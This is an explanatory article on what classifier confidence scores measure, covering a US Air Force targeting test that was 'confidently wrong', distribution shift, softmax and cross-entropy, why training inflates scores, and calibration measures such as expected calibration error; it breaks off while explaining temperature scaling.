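# What AI confidence scores measure, and why a classifier can be confidently wrong about a dog in the snow

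## The claim and the terms it uses

A classifier is a computer program that assigns its input to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "fracture" or "no fracture" for an X-ray. Most classifiers give each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1, which people usually read as the chance that the answer is right. Some critics claim that the score measures internal consistency, roughly how well the input fits what the program has learned, rather than accuracy. This claim is partly right and partly overstated, and how much of it is right depends on how each of its terms is defined.

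### The Air Force targeting test

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer on the US Air Force staff, described a test of an experimental program for recognizing military targets. The program did well when its data came from a sensor with an oblique view and the target was a single surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from another sensor, which was almost directly overhead and looking for several missiles. Simpson said the program's accuracy on these data was "maybe about 25 percent", while its confidence was 90 percent. He called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data its makers had supplied.

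The story comes from one article, Patrick Tucker's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published by the news site Defense One on 9 December. Tucker writes that Simpson spoke "on Monday" but does not name the occasion. It was probably a conference on intelligence technology in Phoenix, since the Defense Intelligence Agency (2021) lists Simpson among the speakers there on Monday 6 December. The agency's summary of his speech mentions only the threat from China, so only the speaker and the date connect that speech to the article.

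Tucker does not identify the model, give the number of images or explain how either percentage was obtained. The 90 percent might be the average of the scores the program gave its answers on the overhead data. It might also be a success rate that the developers had estimated beforehand from oblique data, in which case the story is about a test result that did not carry over to overhead data and has little to do with confidence scores. Simpson's wording ("It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time") fits the first reading better, but a general's spoken summary is weak evidence of what the software computed.

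Later writers have filled the gaps in different ways. *Confident AI*, by the computer scientist Jim Davis (2022), calls the algorithm "deployed", whereas Tucker describes an experimental program. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) places the 25 percent "in real conditions", which Tucker does not. *Problemas en reconocimiento de blancos por parte de la inteligencia artificial*, a Spanish summary from Argentina's defense university, UNDEF, says the program's performance was 90 percent in good conditions and 25 percent in worse ones. Tucker reports no accuracy figure for good conditions. The summary makes the mistake that the critics complain of by presenting a statement about confidence as one about accuracy.

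A more recent study, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), describes its method. It compared the correctness of chatbots' legal conclusions with each chatbot's self-reported confidence on a scale of 1 to 10. Accuracy fell on cases under modern statutes, yet the chatbots' average ratings stayed between 8.8 (Perplexity AI) and 9.4 (ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2). Meta AI was wrong with a rating of 9 or 10 in 31.7% of all cases, Perplexity AI in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%. In one such case, Meta AI treated a point of law as settled, missed that a ruling on it had since been recalled, and rated its confidence 10. Because a rating that a chatbot writes on request differs from a score that a classifier computes, these figures are a parallel to the Air Force case but cannot supply its missing details.

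### Labels, training data and distribution shift

A label is the name of a category, such as "cat", and a photograph's true label names the category it belongs to. Developers collect many photographs with their true labels, rather than writing a rule for telling cats from dogs. These labeled photographs are the training data. Developers then run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers, called its weights, until its answers mostly agree with the true labels. After that, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use.

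The weights capture whatever differences separate the cat pictures from the dog pictures in the training data. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Do You Know When You Don't Know Something?* (2024) gives the example of a bird photograph. Wings rule out both cat and dog, but a standard classifier cannot use that fact because it learned only those differences. It will still answer "cat" or "dog", possibly with a high score.

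A program can do well on its training data by, in effect, memorizing it. Developers therefore set aside some labeled examples, called the held-out test set, train the program on the rest, and count how many of the held-out examples it gets right. This score is a fair guide to how the program will do on new cases as long as they come from the same source as the training data.

That source is the training distribution, meaning the population of cases, with their frequencies, from which the training examples came. The frequencies matter in Davis's example of a robot that moves between indoor and outdoor spaces and has one list of objects to recognize in both. What counts as a chair doesn't change outdoors, but chairs appear there at a different rate, and the rates in the training data have already shaped the classifier's outputs. Davis therefore proposes correcting the outputs whenever the robot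 changes surroundings.

A distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the cases a system meets in use. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series from a research center at Georgetown University, describes a self-driving car that developers trained on San Francisco roads, with no snow in the data, and then deployed in a Boston winter. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) gives the military example of a target-recognition system that excels in clear weather but fails in fog. Showing missiles from above to a program trained on side views would also be a distribution shift.

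An ordinary test result shows none of this. A held-out set comes from the same collection as the training data, so a classifier that scores 95% on it could have almost any accuracy in fog. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) treats accuracy on unseen data from the training distribution and robustness to distribution shift as separate properties, each needing its own test.

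### Confidence score and accuracy

A confidence score is a number between 0 and 1 that a model attaches to its answer. In a classifier, it is usually the largest output of softmax, a formula that gives each possible label a positive number so that the numbers sum to 1. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct on a given set of cases.

A single answer is either right or wrong, so measuring accuracy as a percentage requires a set of cases. The result changes with the set, even when the program's weights stay the same. A confidence score needs only one input. Ultralytics, a company that makes object-detection software, warns its users not to confuse the two because a confidence score applies to an individual prediction, while accuracy applies to an entire dataset.

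Comparing a classifier's scores with its accuracy requires a set of answers. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.9 to each of 100 photographs and gets 90 of them right. Its scores then match its accuracy on those photographs, which is called calibration. The ten wrong answers have the same score as the 90 right ones, so the score can't be used to tell them apart. If only 25 answers had been right, as in the simplest reading of Simpson's figures, each photograph would still have had a score of 0.9, and a user looking at one photograph at a time could not have known that the scores were too high.

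### Two senses of internal consistency

"Internal consistency" can refer to either of two things, and evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other.

One is *fit to learned patterns*, meaning how strongly the features of an input match what the model learned to associate with a label. Some engineering software openly offers a score of this kind. In Altair's *Confidence Score*, the help page for a tool that predicts the physical behavior of designs, the score is 1 − *d*/*d*<sub>ref</sub>, where *d* is the distance from the new design to the nearest training design and *d*<sub>ref</sub> is the largest distance between any two training designs. A new design scores 1 if it is identical to a training design, 0 if *d* equals *d*<sub>ref</sub>, and below 0 if it is further away. The formula does not use the new design's true behavior. Another version of the page, Altair's *Similarity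 Score*, uses what seems a better name for the same quantity. Ansys' *Confidence Score*, from another maker of simulation software, says that a score of 90% "does not guarantee correctness" and suggests only that the model has often encountered similar patterns.

A classifier's softmax score reflects how much better one label fits than the others on the list, not the kind of distance Altair's tool uses. The bird photograph is far from every cat and dog in the training data, so a similarity score would be low. A softmax score can be high even for an input that resembles nothing in the training data.

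The other sense is *self-agreement*, the share of a model's answers that match when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so their answers can differ. If someone asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times and gets "Canberra" eight times, self-agreement is 0.8. *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications* cites Xiao and colleagues, who call the idea that such agreement predicts accuracy the "consistency hypothesis". The measure is useless for an ordinary image classifier, because the same photograph run through the same weights gives the same output every time.

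### The argument

The case for the claim, as it applies to classifiers, has five steps.

1. At the time of use, a model computes its confidence score from the input and its learned weights alone.
2. Training fits those weights to the label frequencies of the training distribution, that is, to how often each label went with inputs of a given kind.
3. So the score matches accuracy at most on average, over many similar cases.
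4. A background can predict the label in the training data without making the label true.
5. Where background and label part, the score can stay high while the answer is wrong.

The critics conclude that the score measures fit to learned patterns and not accuracy.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute, since a program with access to the true label would not need to classify anything. But a score computed without the true label can still carry a good deal of information about it. A weather forecaster works only from today's measurements, yet it can still rain on 70% of the days for which the forecast gave a 70% chance. Whether a classifier's score is informative depends on how training set the weights, which premise 2 covers.

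The words "on average" in premise 3 matter because a method can do well on average and still fail for everyone in a small group. At a workshop for the US Army, summarized in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), the computer scientist Aaron Roth discussed this problem in a method that outputs a set of possible labels. The method guarantees that the set contains the true label in, say, 95% of all cases taken together. If 40 of 1,000 people belong to a minority, the method can fail for all 40, succeed for the other 960, and still exceed its guarantee at 96%. Roth added that the guarantee holds only if new data come from the same distribution as the old. He also described methods that extend the guarantee to groups chosen in advance.

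Confidence can track accuracy on average and still be a poor guide among cases with similar confidence. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) reports both results for VGGT, a model that reconstructs the 3D geometry of a scene from photographs. The study sorted pairs of images into quarters by the model's confidence. VGGT failed on 64% of the pairs in the least confident quarter and 6% in the most confident, so its confidence was related to its accuracy. Within each quarter, though, confidence was nearly useless for telling failures from successes. It scored between 47% and 64% on a scale where 50% is a coin toss and 100% is a perfect ranking. A probe, a small extra model that takes VGGT's internal features as its input, scored between 82% and 92% on the same pairs. The features therefore held information about failure that was missing from the confidence score, which suggests that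 some of the trouble lies in the score and not in the limits that premise 1 describes.

Premise 4 applies to the snow, which the Edge AI and Vision Alliance gives as an example of the accidental peculiarities of a training set that a network can weight too heavily. In the best-known illustration, a classifier labels a husky on snow "wolf". Premise 5 needs separate evidence. VGGT still failed on 12.2% of the pairs in its more confident half, which shows that confident errors happen, but not that backgrounds cause them. The Air Force test doesn't show this either, because the angle and the number of missiles changed, and nobody has reported that the scenery caused the program's errors.

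The argument would need a different form for self-agreement. Ten answers from one language model all come from the same weights, so a mistake in what the model learned can appear in all ten, and the answers would then agree on an error. How often this happens has to be measured, and it can't be inferred from results for image classifiers.

The main objection is that many models are well calibrated. If answers with a score of 0.9 are right nine times in ten, the score tracks accuracy, whatever else it measures, and the "not accuracy" part of the claim is false for those models. According to CSET, well-calibrated uncertainty is achievable in the laboratory, though not easy, and the real difficulty is distribution shift.

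## How a classifier computes its confidence score

Premise 2 of the argument was that training fits a classifier's weights to the label frequencies of the training distribution. If training did this perfectly, the confidence score would be a true probability for photographs from that distribution, and the critics' conclusion would not hold for those photographs. But real training uses a limited number of photographs and tends to push scores above the true frequencies.

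### From image to score

A digital photograph is a list of numbers that record how bright each pixel is in red, green and blue. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which pass this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds the products in many different combinations, and passes the sums on. Between layers, a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative sum with zero.

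Over many layers, the classifier reduces the photograph to a shorter list of numbers called features. One feature might be large for pictures with pointed ears and another for pictures with a pale background. Training sets the weights that produce these features, so nobody chooses them in advance.

The last layer turns the features into one raw score per label, called a logit. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, write the logit of label *c* as

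*z<sub>c</sub>* = *w<sub>c</sub>* · *G*(*x*) + *b<sub>c</sub>*

Here *G*(*x*) is the list of features for photograph *x*, *w<sub>c</sub>* is a list of weights for that label, and *b<sub>c</sub>* is a constant. The dot means to multiply each feature by its weight and add the products. A logit can be any number, positive or negative.

Softmax then converts the logits of all *K* labels into scores:

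*p<sub>c</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>c</sub>*) / [exp(*z*<sub>1</sub>) + exp(*z*<sub>2</sub>) + … + exp(*z<sub>K</sub>*)]

The largest *p* is the confidence score, and its label is the classifier's answer.

Suppose a classifier has only two labels, and a photograph gets a logit of 4 for "wolf" and 1 for "husky". Since exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(1) is about 2.7, the score for "wolf" is 54.6/(54.6 + 2.7), or 95.3%. Doubling both logits, to 8 and 2, keeps the answer as "wolf" but raises its score to 99.8%. Doubling the logits for every photograph would raise the score of every answer without changing any of the answers, so accuracy would stay the same.

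The softmax score depends only on the gaps between logits. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) rewrites it as 1/[1 + Σ exp(−Δ<sub>*j*</sub>)], where Δ<sub>*j*</sub> is the winning logit minus the logit of label *j*, and the sum runs over all the other labels. With two labels, a gap of 3 gives a score of 95.3% whether the logits are 4 and 1 or −4 and −7. The bird photograph can therefore get a high score even if its logits for "cat" and "dog" are both low, as long as one is well above the other.

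In practice the gaps can be much larger than 3. *ADS-C* (2026) measured them for networks trained on standard collections of small photographs. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, the median gap between the two highest logits was 14.4, and the median score was above 0.99999. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the median gap was 5.5, though a tenth of the photographs had gaps below 0.7 and another tenth had gaps above 15. *ADS-C* calls such scores overconfident. Establishing that requires comparing the scores with accuracy, because a network with a high median score may almost always be right on the easier half of its photographs.

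### Cross-entropy loss and true label frequencies

During training, a formula called the loss measures how bad the network's outputs are, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce it. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the score the network gave the true label. With logits of 4 for wolf and 1 for husky, the loss is 0.05 if the animal is a wolf and 3.05 if it is a husky. With logits of 8 and 2, the loss is 0.002 for a wolf and 6.00 for a husky. Doubling the logits therefore lowers the loss by about 0.05 when the answer is right and raises it by about 2.95 when the answer is wrong. This reduces the average loss only if fewer than about one in 65 such answers are wrong.

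Cross-entropy is a strictly proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by forecasting the distribution the outcome comes from, and as strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well.

Suppose 80% of the photographs showing a certain blurred grey animal are of wolves and the rest are of huskies. The network can't tell them apart, so it must give them all the same score for "wolf". The table gives the average cross-entropy loss for four possible scores. For comparison, the last column uses a simpler loss that isn't proper, 1 minus the score of the true label.

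| Score for "wolf" | Average cross-entropy loss | Average of 1 − score of true label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.592 | 0.440 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.320 |
| 0.95 | 0.640 | 0.230 |
| 0.99 | 0.929 | 0.206 |

Cross-entropy is lowest when the score is 0.80, the true frequency. The simpler loss keeps falling as the score approaches 1, so a network trained on it would minimize its loss by giving a score of 1 even for an animal it gets wrong one time in five.

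By the same reasoning, the average cross-entropy over the whole training distribution is lowest when, for each kind of input, the network gives each label a probability equal to that label's true frequency among inputs of that kind. *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities* (Richard and Lippmann, 1991) gives simple proofs of this for both cross-entropy and squared error.

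This is the strongest case for reading a confidence score as a probability. Each training photograph comes with one label and no frequency attached, but under these ideal conditions, minimizing the loss would make the network learn how often each label is correct. The critics' contrast between probability and fit to learned patterns would then disappear, because the score would reflect both.

### What the result assumes

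The result requires an average over the whole training distribution, which in practice means unlimited data. It also requires a network flexible enough to output the true frequency for every input, and a training procedure that finds the right weights. It applies to a case met in use only if that case comes from the training distribution. Richard and Lippmann acknowledged most of these conditions, writing that the accuracy of the estimates depends on the complexity of the network, the amount of training data, and how well those data reflect the true frequencies.

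A classifier that isn't flexible enough can give inaccurate scores even with unlimited training data. One example is logistic regression, a simple classifier that computes a single weighted sum of its inputs and converts it to a score along an S-shaped curve. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which each input is one number. One class is spread evenly between −3 and 1, the other between −1 and 3, and both are equally common. The true frequency of the second class is therefore 50% between −1 and 1, where the classes overlap, and 100% above 1. An S-shaped curve can't stay flat at 50% and then jump to 100%. The curve with the lowest cross-entropy gives inputs just below 1 a score of about 0.8 for the second class, although only half of them belong to it.

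Błasiok and colleagues also show that a network can be calibrated without reaching this ideal. If answers with a score of 0.9 are right only 70% of the time, replacing every 0.9 with 0.7 would lower the average loss. They prove that, for any strictly proper loss, scores are perfectly calibrated exactly when no such replacement can lower the loss. Scores can meet this condition and still be far from the true frequencies for individual photographs. They suggest, as a heuristic rather than a theorem, that large networks come close to meeting it because a few extra layers could carry out any simple replacement, so thorough training would already have made it.

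The logits themselves depend on the training distribution. According to *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026), each logit of a classifier trained with cross-entropy includes the logarithm of its label's frequency in training, added to the evidence from the input. If the training photographs contained nine wolves for every husky, this adds about 2.2 to the gap in favor of "wolf". Subtracting this from the gap of 3 in the earlier example leaves 0.8, which gives a score of 69% instead of 95.3%. The lower score would be correct for the same photograph in a place where the two animals are equally common. Davis's correction for a robot that moves outdoors uses this arithmetic. It works when only the label frequencies have changed, and it requires knowing the new frequencies.

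If nearly all snowy photographs in the training distribution show wolves, a high wolf score for an indistinct animal on snow is correct for that distribution, and training on more photographs from it would not lower the score.

### Why training inflates scores

A real training set is finite, and each photograph in it usually appears with only one label. A given wolf photograph is therefore labeled "wolf" 100% of the time. Cross-entropy is lowest when scores match label frequencies. With unlimited data, this leads to a score of 0.8 for a label that is correct 80% of the time, but in a finite training set it pushes the score for each photograph's label toward 1. Softmax gives exactly 1 only if the gap between logits is infinite, so widening a finite gap always lowers the loss further.

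While the network still gets some training photographs wrong, larger logits make those errors more confident, and each confident error adds heavily to the loss. Once the network classifies every training photograph correctly, doubling all the logits lowers the loss on every photograph, and doubling them again lowers it further.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) analyzes how this affects a linear classifier, which uses weighted sums of its inputs and has no hidden layers. The analysis assumes separable data, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The paper proves that the weights then grow forever, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.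 The proportions between the weights, which determine the answers, settle down while the overall size, which determines the scores, keeps increasing. At this rate, going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles the logits, raising the score in the wolf example from 95.3% to 99.8%.

The proof covers linear classifiers and a few restricted cases of deeper networks, such as training one layer while the others stay fixed. For an ordinary deep network, Soudry and colleagues ran an experiment on CIFAR-10 instead of giving a proof. An epoch is one pass through the training photographs, and the validation figures come from photographs outside the training set.

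| | Epoch 50 | Epoch 400 | Epoch 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |

As training went on, the network made fewer mistakes on new photographs, but its loss on them more than doubled. If nearly all of that loss came from the mistakes, each one added about 4 at epoch 50 and about 13 at epoch 4,000. That would mean that when the network was wrong, it typically gave the true label a score between 1% and 2% at epoch 50, and about two in a million at epoch 4,000.

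Soudry and colleagues advise developers to monitor the error rate rather than the validation loss, because a rising loss doesn't necessarily mean the model is getting worse. That is reasonable for someone who needs only the answers, but someone who uses the scores to decide which answers to check would be better off with the network from epoch 50.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), published the same year, is the best-known report of this pattern. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. At epoch 250, they cut the size of the training steps by a factor of ten, and both the error and the loss on test photographs dropped at once. Over the rest of training, the test error fell further, from 29% to 27%, but the test loss rose. They concluded that the network had become more accurate while its probabilities became less reliable.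 They also found that scores were less trustworthy in deeper and wider networks, and in networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but said they could not claim to have shown causes. These networks are now old, but the mechanism applies to any classifier trained many times over on a limited set of examples.

In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied logistic regression with more weights than training examples and with partly random labels, so that no classifier could be right every time. They proved that if gradient descent stops at the right moment, the scores approach the true probabilities as the number of examples grows. If it runs forever, the average squared distance between score and true probability stays above a fixed positive number. The theorem assumes that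 the inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution and that the labels come from a logistic model. The right stopping moment also depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so developers can't use the theorem to work out when to stop.

The validation loss is only an approximate guide to when training should stop. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) split the loss into two parts, one for scores that are too high or too low and one for failure to tell the labels apart. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the two parts reached their lowest values at different times, so stopping when the total was lowest was best for neither. They recommend training until the network separates the labels as well as it can, then correcting the scores.

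Mislabeled training data make the inflation worse. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with the original labels and with two sets of human labels, one about 9% wrong and the other about 40% wrong. Under standard training, confidence reached its maximum within tens of epochs, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grew with the share of wrong labels. An alternative method, which refines its scores in several steps and learns from rewards, raised its confidence more slowly and to a lower maximum when the labels were noisier. It finished with a smaller gap than standard training on all three sets. However, its scores were far too low early in training, so stopping too soon would leave the classifier underconfident.

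A classifier can be overconfident even if it is too small to memorize its training data. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved that logistic regression is overconfident even when the model is exactly right for the data and there are many more examples than weights. With limited data, the fitted weights partly fit random quirks of the sample, which tilt them away from the true weights and make them too large. The excess confidence is roughly proportional to *d*/*n*, the number of weights divided by the number of examples, so twice as many examples should halve it. In a simulation with 100 weights and 2,000 examples, the scores were too high at every level of confidence. The theorem covers training without a penalty on large weights, and such a penalty generally reduces the effect. Learning from data doesn't always cause overconfidence,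 since Bai and colleagues also constructed a classifier that uses a different curve from the usual S-shape and is underconfident at some levels.

*No Free Efficiency* points out that a larger gap between logits increases the mismatch between scores and accuracy only where scores are already too high and accuracy doesn't keep up. It proposes that fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, can produce this situation when the new dataset is small. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) finds across earlier work that methods that restrain the growth of the gaps, or make them less fragile, tend to bring scores closer to accuracy.

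The amount of training data may explain why some newer models have trustworthy scores without any correction. Berta and colleagues note that this is often true of models that go through a very large dataset once, and that fine-tuning can undo it. Błasiok and colleagues favor the explanation that, with so much data, lowering the loss on the training examples is almost the same as lowering it on new ones. A network that rarely meets the same example twice has little opportunity to learn that each one is 100% certain. Such training comes close to the unlimited data that the proof about true frequencies assumes, but the proof also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data.

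### Scores far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a theorem about how unreliable confidence scores can be for inputs unlike anything in the training data. The theorem applies to networks that use ReLU between layers. ReLU either leaves a number unchanged or replaces it with zero, so such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within any one region, each logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.

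Multiplying all the values of an input *x* by a growing number α moves the input in a straight line away from the origin. Since there are only finitely many regions, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. If the logit for "wolf" is 2α + 1 and the logit for "husky" is 1.5α + 3, the gap at α = 10 is 3, which again gives a score of 95.3%. At α = 20, the gap is 8 and the score is 99.97%. The gap grows without limit, so the score approaches 1.

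Hein and colleagues proved that this happens for almost every starting input, provided that no two labels have identical weights for the input values in any region. If two labels did, their logits would grow at the same rate and the gap between them would stay constant. They consider the condition very weak, since it is hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it in all the outer regions. Dividing all the logits by a constant after training, the usual correction for overconfidence, doesn't help because a gap that grows without limit still does so after division.

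Radial basis function networks behave differently. In these networks, each logit is a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions centered on the training examples, and each function shrinks rapidly toward zero with distance from its center. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so with *K* labels each gets a score close to 1/*K*. Hein and colleagues give a formula for how far away an input must be. For two labels, functions of the form exp(−distance²) and a total difference of 10 between the labels' weights, both scores lie between 45% and 55% once the input is about 2.2 units from the nearest training example. High confidence far from the data therefore depends on the network's design.

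Some changes to a ReLU network also avoid the theorem's conclusion. Rashid and colleagues point out that layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a network separately for each input, keeps the logits bounded however far away the input is. Batch normalization, which rescales using averages from the training data, may not. Bounded logits keep a score from approaching 1 as the input moves farther away, but if the bounds allow a gap of 6 between logits, the score can still reach 99.8%. Rashid and colleagues therefore add an extra label for unfamiliar inputs. Its logit grows with the squares of the features, so it eventually exceeds all the others.

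The theorem requires inputs that can grow indefinitely, but pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, usually scaled to 0 and 1. It therefore doesn't predict the score for an ordinary photograph of a husky on snow.

Hein and colleagues tested whether networks also give very high scores to meaningless images whose pixel values are within the valid range. They trained four networks on four standard image collections, gave them images of random noise, and scaled up the pixel values until the score reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor ranged from 1.5 to 28 across the collections. They then forced the scaled values back into the valid range, and between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still got scores above 95%. So meaningless images with valid pixel values can get very high scores, although these images were constructed to get them.

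Photographs from other collections are a more realistic test. The network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of animal and vehicle photographs, gave an average score of 0.95 to test photographs from that collection and 0.80 to photographs of house numbers, which none of its labels fit. Hein and colleagues then trained a new version with a penalty for high scores on noise. The average for house numbers fell to 0.26, with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. The average for photographs from CIFAR-100, which show other everyday objects and animals in the same style, stayed at 0.76.

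## Calibration: when confidence matches the rate of correct answers

Cross-entropy loss moves a classifier's confidence scores toward the true label frequencies, while a limited training set raises them. Researchers can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger in a given classifier, so they compare its scores with the share of answers it gets right on photographs it wasn't trained on.

### What calibration requires

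A classifier is calibrated if, for every value *p*, a fraction *p* of its answers with confidence *p* are correct. Guo and colleagues write this as

P(*Ŷ* = *Y* | *P̂* = *p*) = *p*, for all *p* between 0 and 1

Here *Ŷ* is the classifier's answer, *Y* is the true label and *P̂* is the confidence score. The vertical bar means "given that".

This definition covers only the score of the winning label. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from full calibration, which covers the probabilities of all the labels. Suppose a classifier gives many photographs 0.7 for "wolf", 0.2 for "husky" and 0.1 for "fox". If 70% of them show wolves and the other 30% show foxes, the confidence score is calibrated but the other two probabilities are wrong. The critics' claim is about the confidence score, so the weaker definition is enough to test it.

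Calibration depends on the population of cases. A forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is calibrated in a town where it rains on 30% of days and badly miscalibrated in a desert. Likewise, a classifier is calibrated only for a particular distribution of cases.

Brain scans give a practical example. Each scan consists of many images, called slices, and slices from the same patient tend to look alike. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) compared two ways of dividing slices into training and test sets. One kept each patient's slices together, so all the test patients were new. The other divided slices without regard to patient, so the same patient could appear in both sets. For ResNet50, a widely used image network, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3.2 percentage points with new patients and 0.3 points when patients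 could overlap. Three other networks showed the same pattern. A hospital would need the figure for new patients, and even that might not hold for its own scans, since the study didn't measure calibration on an independent group of patients.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' numerical values. A classifier can have good calibration, high accuracy or good discrimination without the other two, as these three sets of 100 answers show.

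| Scores and results | Calibration | Accuracy | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| All score 0.60, and 60 are right | Perfect | 60% | None |
| All score 0.60, and 95 are right | Scores far too low | 95% | None |
| 40 right answers score 0.99, and 60 wrong answers score 0.97 | Scores far too high | 40% | Perfect |

In a place where 60% of the animals are wolves, a program could produce the top row by ignoring the photograph and always answering "wolf" with a score of 0.60. Its average score would match its accuracy, but the scores would be useless for deciding which answers to check. In the bottom row, a user could remove all the errors by rejecting every answer with a score below 0.98, even though 0.97 looks nearly certain.

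Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, found a real case close to the top row when they compared 21 classifiers on two-label tasks with tabular data. One classifier ignored its inputs and always gave the average label frequencies. It had the best average rank on a measure of calibration, but it tended to beat only three of the others on cross-entropy loss, which also rewards telling the labels apart. A low calibration error is therefore weak evidence that the scores carry information about individual cases, unless the scores also vary from case to case.

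### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Scores can take any value between 0 and 1, so few answers share the same one. Researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, such as 0.9 to 1.0, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of answers in that bin that are correct.

A reliability diagram plots this comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. The points for a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin contains, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a few of them.

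Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> (*n<sub>m</sub>*/*n*) · |acc<sub>*m*</sub> − conf<sub>*m*</sub>|

Here *n<sub>m</sub>* is the number of answers in bin *m*, *n* is the total number of answers, and acc<sub>*m*</sub> and conf<sub>*m*</sub> are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a classifier gives 100 answers, 60 with a score of 0.95 and 40 with a score of 0.65.

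| Score | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 0.65 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.09, often written as 9%. All of the error comes from the more confident answers, which readers can't tell from the ECE alone. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.15 in this example.

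One weakness of ECE is that sampling noise makes the usual estimate positive even for a perfectly calibrated model, according to *V-ECE* (2026). If a calibrated classifier gives 100 answers with a score of 0.9, the number of correct answers will often be 87 or 93 rather than 90, and the gap between score and accuracy will average about 2.4 percentage points. Larger test sets reduce this error.

Binning can also make the estimate too low because it can hide opposite errors within a bin, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes. Suppose 50 answers score 0.91 and are all right, while another 50 score 0.99 and 45 are right. In a single bin from 0.9 to 1.0, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the measured error is zero. Yet each group's scores are off by 0.09, and the group with the higher scores is less accurate.

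*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out that ECE computed from exact scores instead of bins can jump when the scores barely change. If 100 answers all score 0.700 and 70 are right, the ECE is zero. Raising the scores of the 70 right answers to 0.701 makes it 0.42, because every answer at 0.701 is now right and every answer at 0.700 is wrong. Yet the new scores are more useful, since they separate right answers from wrong ones.

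Studies also differ in how many bins they use and where they place the boundaries, so a difference of one percentage point in calibration error between two papers means little. A difference of ten points is hard to explain by binning.

### Temperature scaling and the results of 2017

Guo and colleagues reported such a difference in 2017. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet, a much older five-layer network. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Two other networks had ECEs of 5.5% and 6.3% on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs with a thousand labels. Most of the networks they tested had ECEs between 4% and 10%. A network that read house numbers had an ECE of 0.4%, but it got 2% of its answers wrong, which left little room for overconfidence.

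Guo and colleagues then corrected the scores with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number *T* before applying softmax. In the earlier example, logits of 4 for "wolf" and 1 for "husky" gave a gap of 3 and a score of 95.3%. Setting *T* to 1.5 reduces the gap to 2 and the score to 88.1%, and setting it to 3 reduces them to 1 and 73.1%. A *T* below 1 widens the gap and raises the score.

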